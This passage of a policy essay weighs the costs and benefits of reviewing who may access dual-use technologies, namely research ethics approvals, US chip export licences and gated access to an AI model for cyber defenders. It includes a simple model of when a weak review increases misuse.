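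Most of those boards took no more than 13 weeks, but six took between 21 and 47. Data collection started up to 11 months late in some places, and one organisation took a smaller part in the study. None of the extra reviews changed the protocol. Most boards already knew the study, which gave it an advantage over a new one. In the first round, approval from 45 boards had taken 18 months.

A review that finds nothing wrong can still be worthwhile, since nobody could have known the result in advance. But 48 more committees examined the plan after the first had checked it and improved the application. This is a good argument for having one board review the study thoroughly and letting the others rely on its decision.

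Exporters also face delays. The US process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, excluding pauses, but Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stalled. An official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Turmoil at the Bureau of Industry and Security was one reason, and staffing may be another. GAO found that the bureau's licensing arm had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the bureau's workload had grown. At the 2024 staffing level, the approximately 30,500 applications in 2025 would come to roughly 140 per position, and many of those employees do other work.

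In cybersecurity, delaying defenders' access to a model can make attacks easier. In April 2026, CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, was among the defenders without access to Mythos Preview. CISA would pass any identity check, so a count of rejected applications would not include this kind of harm.

Anthropic's partners reported 129,000 vulnerabilities, or about 160 a month each across 200 partners and four months. A typical organisation would find fewer, because Anthropic chose partners with unusually important software, but even a month's delay for review could leave many flaws in place. Some defenders who can't wait will presumably use an open model instead, and the licensor's monitoring won't cover them.

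Delay may do more harm than refusal. If each of the 9,405 honest applicants whom the hypothetical licensor approved waited two weeks, they would wait about 360 years in total, or six years for each of the 60 misusers it refused. That might be worthwhile if the misusers were planning attacks on hospitals, but far too long if they only wanted to break a minor licence term. A licensor can reduce the harm by giving low-risk applicants quick, limited access while it checks whether they should have more.

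### Is a weak review worse than none?

A weak review can do harm by reassuring people. GAO's fictitious device company gained credibility with an ethics board through unverified paperwork, and the National Research Council worried that polygraphs could give similar false reassurance. A licensor that believes a review will keep misusers out might likewise release a technology it would otherwise have withheld.

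How much reassurance it takes to cancel the benefit depends on how good the review is. Let M be the misuse that would follow an unreviewed release, d the share of it that the review prevents, and r the chance that the licensor would have released nothing without the review. Expected misuse is then:

- with the review: (1 − d) × M
- without it: (1 − r) × M

The review increases total misuse when r, the chance that the licensor would have held back without it, is greater than d, the share of misuse it prevents. If it prevents 60% of misuse, it does harm only when that chance is above 60%. If it prevents 10%, an 11% chance is enough. This comparison counts only misuse, so a release could still be worthwhile for its benefits.

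For the H200, r could be high, because the United States had a presumption of denial for license applications before it adopted the new conditions. If officials would have kept that policy without the promise of customer checks, the new policy should be compared with a ban, and it probably prevents less misuse than a ban would. If they had already decided to allow the sales, the checks can only have helped prevent misuse.

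The case for imperfect reviews is that many misusers are lazy, unskilled or short of money. An identity check that a spy agency could beat may still stop a teenager with a stolen password, and a few days of extra work may persuade a petty fraudster to try something else. Clymer and colleagues' model of hosted AI relies on this kind of friction.

The friction that reviews add works best when attackers have no easier route. An unskilled attacker who can't pass Anthropic's review but can download a capable open model loses very little. The open model may still be hard for the attacker to run, or may be some months behind Anthropic's, so friction can be useful while that gap lasts. It is much less useful where a single expert could do most of the damage, because experts are the most able to get past it.

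A licensor can learn who its customers are from a review, even if it refuses nobody. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer identification, the US government can't know how China uses its computing power or how companies evade existing rules. An accurate customer list would make it easier to trace a diverted chip or choose a company to inspect. But someone has to check the list and follow up on what it reveals, and the audits of American end-use checks found that officials often missed this step.
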